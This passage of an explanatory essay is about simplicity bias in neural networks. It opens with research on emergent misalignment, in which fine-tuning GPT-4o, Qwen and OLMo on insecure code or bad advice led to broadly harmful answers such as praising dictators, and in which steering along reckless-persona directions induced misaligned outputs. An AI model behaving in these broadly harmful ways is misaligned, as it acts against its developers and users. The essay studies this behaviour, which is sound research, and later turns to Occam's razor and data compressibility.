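In the experiments above, researchers trained small networks from scratch. The same problem arises in large language models during fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, for example by praising dictators. They called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means that a model acts against what its developers and users want.

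Betley and colleagues' fine-tuning data fit both a narrow rule, to write insecure code, and a broad one, to behave badly in general. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the broad change in behaviour largely disappeared when the same code was presented as material for a security course.

The effect also occurs without training on code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight other subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Each dataset made the model broadly misaligned to a similar degree, and more than insecure code did.

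Reported rates of misaligned answers vary widely. Betley and colleagues found them in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on 48 preregistered questions. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a smaller open model, OLMo 3 7B, gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning and misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports rates of 87–93% for models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports or bad medical advice. These figures are not comparable because, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), they depend on the questions, the model that judges the answers, and the score that counts as misaligned.

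### Is the broad change simpler?

A model trained on much of the internet can already imitate reckless and malicious speakers, so the broad rule may be the simpler change. Suppose it takes 10 bits to specify "answer as a reckless speaker would" and 20 more to add "but only about medicine". If every training example is about medicine, both changes fit equally well, and no number of examples will make the narrow one preferable. Now suppose the data also include good answers on other topics, and the broad change needs an extra half a bit to encode each one. With more than 40 of these answers, the narrow change gives the shorter total code.

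In work from 2025 and 2026, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues compared the broad and narrow changes in one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced the broad change. The model learned the narrow one only when the researchers added a penalty for altering its answers on other topics. When the weight changes had the same norm, the broad version fitted the training data better, and its fit worsened less when the researchers randomly perturbed the weights.

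This is the most direct comparison so far of two rules in a large model, because both versions exist and can be measured in the same way. The result agrees with two earlier ideas of simplicity, small norm and tolerance of imprecise weights. But Turner, Soligo and colleagues chose these measurements when it was already known which change ordinary training produces. They also report that experts surveyed before the first results were published did not predict emergent misalignment, so simplicity has explained the effect only in retrospect.

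Nadaf looked for the broad rule in the same Qwen model before any fine-tuning. He gave the model the same text to read after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and after one that described the speaker as careful. The differences in the model's internal activity pointed in similar directions for four unrelated subjects. When he removed those directions throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions made no difference. When he added the reckless-versus-careful directions to the original model, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

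These results support the assumption that the broad change uses something the model already has. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so the intervention did not turn a broad change into a narrow one. The evidence comes from one model and one author.

Nadaf also divided a fixed number of bad examples among four subjects, and broad misalignment increased by more than he could attribute to the greater variety or to the sum of the separate effects. Description length predicts such an increase, because a narrow rule has to list each subject the data cover, while the description of the broad rule stays the same length.

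Nadaf found that the loss curved about seven times as steeply along the directions he identified as along random ones. This fits less well with the version of the simplicity account in which the broad change is easy because the loss hardly varies in that direction. It does not directly contradict the result of Turner, Soligo and colleagues, because Nadaf measured curvature around the original model and they perturbed the fine-tuned ones. But it does mean that "easier to represent" cannot simply mean "flat" at every stage of training.

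### Other explanations of the broad change

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes a model's earlier safety training rather than teaching it a broad rule. The security-course control counts against this as a full explanation, since the same code should do the same damage whether or not it is requested for a course. But Nadaf did not reproduce the difference between the two conditions in the answers of his Qwen models. After fine-tuning on insecure code, 1.8–5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5–8.0% after fine-tuning on the educational version.

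Another proposal is that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to represent different characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which models answered questionnaires while playing various roles. After fine-tuning on harmful data, their answers varied more when the same question was repeated in the same role. A model that had only switched to a different character should still be able to play the others consistently.

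Some of the reported behaviour may come from features of the data that nobody intended as rules. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost at once, largely because of a difference in response length. When the researchers evened out the lengths but kept the content, the quick recovery disappeared, and models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Data that fit both a narrow and a broad rule may therefore also fit a third rule, based on length, that is simpler than either.

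The learned behaviour is also not uniformly broad. After training on wrong career advice, OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers most often to questions about safety and harm, which resemble the training data, and less often to questions about its worldview or everyday relationships. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately across eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave quite differently. Predicting these patterns from simplicity would require comparing many partly broad rules, but the existing measurements compare only two rules.

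## Why simpler functions should be right more often

If we know exactly which rule a learner finds simplest, we can say what it will predict, but not whether the prediction is right. That depends on how often the problems it meets have simple answers. In the example modulo 19, suppose that a fraction q of the problems are straight lines, and the rest are drawn at random from all 19¹⁹ functions. A random line maps each of 4, 8 and 11 to itself with probability 1/361, and a random function does so with probability 1/6,859. After the three observations, the odds that the true function is a line are therefore 19q to 1 − q.

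If half of all problems are lines, the probability of a line is now 95%. If one problem in a hundred is a line, the probability is 16%, and if one in ten thousand is, it is 0.2%. The observations multiply the odds by 19 in every case, but they provide no evidence about q, the proportion of problems that are lines. Defending Occam's razor therefore requires a reason to think q is large.

### From simple classes to simple functions

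Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that recent explanations of deep learning assume a large q without defending it. They start from the classical theorems, which guarantee a small gap between training and test error for any class of low capacity. The guarantee holds wherever the data come from, so it doesn't assume that simple functions are more often true. A bad choice of class shows up as high training error. Calling low capacity "simplicity" does no harm here, because a theorem already connects it to generalisation.

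Large networks fall outside these theorems because they can fit random labels. Researchers have therefore more recently studied which of the many functions that fit the data training tends to produce, and found that these have a small norm, a smooth shape or a short description. They call such functions simple, and conclude that this simplicity is why the network generalises. Mikhail Belkin, for example, wrote in 2021 that choosing the smoothest function that fits the data represents "a very pure form of Occam's razor".

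The conclusion requires that, among functions that fit the data, the simpler ones are usually more accurate. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that shows this, and they doubt that a robust one is likely, since the simplicity of a single function depends on the language used to describe it. In their view, the argument now relies on the word "simplicity" where it used to rely on a theorem.

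A class of simple functions is always small, because there are few short descriptions, but a small class can also consist entirely of complex functions. If someone picks a thousand of the 19¹⁹ functions at random before seeing any data, almost all of them will take about 80 bits to write out. Yet the classical guarantee for this class is the same as for the thousand simplest functions. Judea Pearl observed in 1978 that the simplicity of the members is "only incidental" to such arguments.

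The Occam bound relates the description length of a single function to its error on new data, so it looks like a counterexample. Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that such bounds are tight only when the functions that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen code, which is an assumption about the problem. They note that Lotfi and colleagues justify this assumption in a 2022 paper on compression bounds by appealing to structure in real datasets.

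This reply overstates the contrast with the classical theory. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that a small class also gives low error only if it contains a function that fits. Like the classical bounds, the Occam bound holds for any source of data, and in both cases the training results show whether the assumption was good. Their objection is stronger for networks that fit noisy labels perfectly, where the bound is loose. It is also right about the larger question of why short functions fit real data so often, which neither kind of theorem explains.

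### A simple world

The most direct answer is that the world itself is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposed in 2025 that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. He accepts that nobody can ultimately justify this principle, but argues that we need some fundamental principle to explain why induction works and that this one is a good candidate. Sterkenburg and colleagues link the related assumption that the world is simple to a 2017 paper by Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick.

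Critics doubt the claim that the world is simple when it is stated this generally. They say the success of machine learning may be evidence that the world is simple, but that simplicity was supposed to explain the success. A hypothesis can explain the evidence that supports it, as a fire explains smoke, but it also needs consequences that someone can check separately.

Simple laws alone would not make simpler functions right more often. The law of the cellular automaton rule 30 can be written in eight bits, but transformers could not learn to predict the automaton's state after 48 steps.

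A more mathematical version of the argument uses the coding theorem, which explained why random networks rarely compute any particular complex function. The theorem applies equally to whatever process produces real problems. If describing that process takes 1,000 bits, a function that takes 5,000 bits to describe has a probability of at most about 2⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cites a result of this type, that any bias in the distribution of target functions must be towards low complexity, and adds that this makes simplicity a good choice on average but not on every task.

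Even the claim about averages needs care. As with random networks, the theorem only limits the probability of each complex function separately, so most problems could still be complex.

Solomonoff's theory rests on a weaker assumption, that some computable process generates the data. Sterkenburg considers even this hard to evaluate, and recalls the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that, as far as he knew, the limits on what statisticians can compute do not apply to nature.

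### How compressible real datasets are

Goldblum and colleagues tried to answer part of the question by measuring how well real data compresses. They compressed collections of Amazon reviews and recorded speech with bzip2, an ordinary file compressor, and included the size of the decompression program. The reviews came to 393 megabytes and the speech to 8.36 gigabytes. When the same data was randomly shuffled first, the results were 837 megabytes and 9.69 gigabytes. Some of the compression therefore came from the order of the data, not just from a wasteful file format.

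These figures concern the inputs, but learning also requires the labels to be compressible given the inputs. Goldblum and colleagues found that they were for most of the datasets they tried. However, compressible labels and successful learning are nearly the same fact, so neither explains the other. Suppose a classifier takes 20,000 bits to describe and has a log loss of 0.4 bits on each of 100,000 yes-or-no labels. Sending the classifier and then the labels takes about 60,000 bits instead of 100,000, so the labels are compressible because a compact classifier predicts them. Conversely, Goldblum and colleagues prove that no classifier of limited size can predict random labels much better than chance when there are enough of them.

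Their tests across domains are more informative. They turned the rows of tables, on subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks, into small pictures with one pixel for each feature, and trained convolutional networks on them. Such networks suit photographs, where neighbouring pixels are related, but the neighbouring pixels in these pictures were unrelated. The networks still predicted well, and compression bounds accounted for most of their accuracy. This is good evidence that a bias developed for photographs has some use elsewhere, though it does not show that the bias is the best one for tables.

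Goldblum and colleagues also found this preference in GPT-3 models, which gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer arithmetic formulas. (The formula (2 + i) × i, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15.) Because GPT-3 had already learned from human text, they also tested GPT-2 networks with random weights. For this test, they measured the complexity of each 100-bit string by the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated.

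| Source of the strings | Average length of the shortest block |
|---|---|
| Fair coin tosses | 98.36 |
| Largest GPT-2 tested, random weights | 98.00 |
| Largest GPT-2 tested, after training | 46.34 |

The difference between the first two rows is statistically clear but tiny. On this measure, nearly all of the trained model's preference for repetition came from its training data, so the experiment only weakly supports the idea that the architecture was suited to real text before training.

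### One learner for many problems

If different problems need different biases, a learner could try several and keep whichever works best. Goldblum and colleagues point out that this takes surprisingly little held-out data. If a learner tests 100 million models on 20,000 held-out examples and keeps the best one, the union bound gives a 99% probability that the chosen model's error on new data will exceed its error on those examples by at most about 2.4 percentage points. (Goldblum and colleagues give a looser figure of 3.4.) The learner doesn't have to know in advance which bias suits the problem, provided that one of the models has it and that new cases come from the same source as the held-out examples.

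They also combined two image networks, the small GoogLeNet and the large ViT-B/16, into a single learner. It mixes their outputs but penalises use of the large network, so it relies on the small one unless the large one fits noticeably better.

| Test accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.0 | 48.1 | 81.1 |
| Combination | 93.9 | 72.0 | 81.1 |

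The combination matched the better network on two datasets and came within about three points of it on the third. All three datasets are collections of photographs, so the experiment is evidence that one learner can handle small and large datasets, but it does not test different kinds of problem.

### Past success and accessible predictors

All this evidence comes from datasets that people have already examined. Using it to justify a simplicity bias on the next dataset is therefore open to Ebtekar and colleagues' counting argument about past problems. Goldblum and colleagues concede that no proof can establish facts about the distribution of real datasets.

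How serious the circularity is depends on what one wants to justify. An engineer who already trusts induction can reasonably treat a long record of compressible datasets as evidence that the next one will be compressible too, as she does with any other regularity. But some advocates of Occam's razor want to use the record to justify induction itself, which it cannot do.

Ebtekar and colleagues avoid this circularity with a guarantee that a learner who starts from accessible functions cannot do much worse than any rival she could have built. The two functions modulo 19 differ in accessibility. A program can settle on f₁(x) = x after seeing only that 4 goes to 4, because "return the input" is easy to write. Nobody has an equally short program that picks out f₂ before seeing all three observations, since it would have to contain information equivalent to those observations.

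Sterkenburg compares arguments of this form to Hans Reichenbach's twentieth-century defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that we cannot prove induction will succeed, but hoped to show that it succeeds if any method does.

This guarantee gives someone who knows nothing about q a reason to prefer accessible functions, but no reason to expect q to be large, because it holds even if every predictor she could build does badly. Real networks are much more accurate than chance. That accuracy depends on the problems people give them, so a theorem that holds for all data cannot explain it.

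What counts as accessible also changes over time. An engineer today can use a transformer with a line or two of code, but nobody could in 1960, although someone with unlimited computation might have found the design. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open how much of that design is a historical accident and how much follows from the task of predicting language. An accident would give us no reason to think the transformer's preferences are right.

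### Data that people made simple

Part of the explanation may be how people produce datasets. They decide what to measure, which categories to use and how to standardise the records. They tend to choose categories that people can readily tell apart, such as the birds, ships and trucks in CIFAR-10, rather than sort photographs by whether the sum of the pixel values is odd.

Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss this possibility without endorsing it. It requires only that collecting and sorting the data leaves simple patterns for a learner to find. They stress that nobody has to put specific patterns in by hand, since image classifiers receive only colour values and have to find the patterns themselves. They think the idea explains less about text from the internet, which people have done little more than identify as language.

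An experiment by Teney and colleagues supports the idea that a task's complexity depends partly on how people set it up. They varied a network's activation function, which each unit applies to its total input, because the usual choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), contributes much of the simplicity bias. They defined the function by the heights of about 50 points joined by straight lines. A program repeatedly trained a new network with the current function, measured its loss on held-out data, and adjusted the heights to reduce that loss.

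On four standard image datasets, the learned functions classified images barely better than ReLU. When the program started from ReLU, it arrived at a function very close to GeLU, a smooth variant already widely used. Teney and colleagues then trained networks on the same images to output the class number as a single quantity, so that a handwritten 7 should produce the value 7. Accuracy fell, and the learned functions were now clearly better than ReLU.

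Complexity here means how much a network's output goes up and down along straight paths between training images. In the numerical version of the task, the more accurate networks tended to compute more complex functions, but in the ordinary version they did not. The images and the correct answers were the same in both. A numerical output has to jump between values that have little to do with visual similarity, so changing only the form of the answer made the task harder for a simplicity-biased learner.

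### Claims about one kind of task

A more modest approach is to explain why a particular bias suits a particular kind of data, without seeking a general principle. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, Robert Batterman and James Woodward argued in 2025 that real photographs follow very specific probability distributions, with characteristic correlations and power laws, and that deep networks succeed because they are good at finding this structure. Karkada and colleagues take a similar approach in their work on kernels, using the directions in which the images vary to calculate what a learner will recover.

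Such claims are easier to test than a claim about the whole world. But Sterkenburg and colleagues regard them as something of a retreat, because a separate account for each domain is less general than the classical theorems. They add that it is unclear whether Batterman and Woodward would call the structure they describe simplicity.

Tables of data are a good reason to take the local approach seriously. A small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can abruptly change the right answer, which rarely happens with photographs. Teney and colleagues expected a simplicity bias to hurt performance on such data and tested 16 real classification datasets. Ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than boosted decision trees, which handle sudden jumps easily. Networks with learned activation functions matched the trees, and networks with a separate learned function for each column sometimes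 beat them.

The best level of complexity varied between tables. On some, simple functions were the most accurate and ReLU did quite well, while on others accuracy peaked at a much higher complexity. This qualifies the result of Goldblum and colleagues on tables turned into pictures. A bias towards simplicity can be far better than no bias and still be too strong for the problem. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* also warns that too strong a bias makes complex functions hard to find.

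Teney and colleagues chose in advance the domains where they expected ReLU to do badly, which makes the results more convincing. However, their program searched for accuracy rather than complexity, so it may have improved the networks in other ways too. On photographs of house numbers, networks with learned functions and networks with ReLU had different accuracies at the same measured complexity, so being too simple was only part of what was wrong with the original bias.

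### When a simple feature stops working

A simplicity bias can also do harm when the training data contain an easy clue that later fails. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) gave an early demonstration using artificial data in which several features each predicted the label. A single dividing line separated the classes on one feature, while on each of the others the classes alternated across five bands. When the experimenters scrambled the simple feature, the trained networks did no better than chance, even though the other features still predicted the label. Scrambling all the others instead left the networks' performance perfect.

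Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way, and adding more of the complex features did not help. Description length predicts this, because a second feature saves no bits once the simple feature predicts every label.

In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier demonstrations of simplicity bias relied on partly artificial data because it is hard to say what counts as a feature in real data. They give a rigorous definition and establish the effect for networks with one hidden layer.

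Teney and colleagues report that different learned activation functions can steer a network towards different features of the same images. The clue that is easiest for one network to learn may not be the easiest for another, so a designer could in principle choose a network that ignores a misleading clue. But both clues fit the training data equally well, so the designer would need other information to tell which one will keep working on new images.
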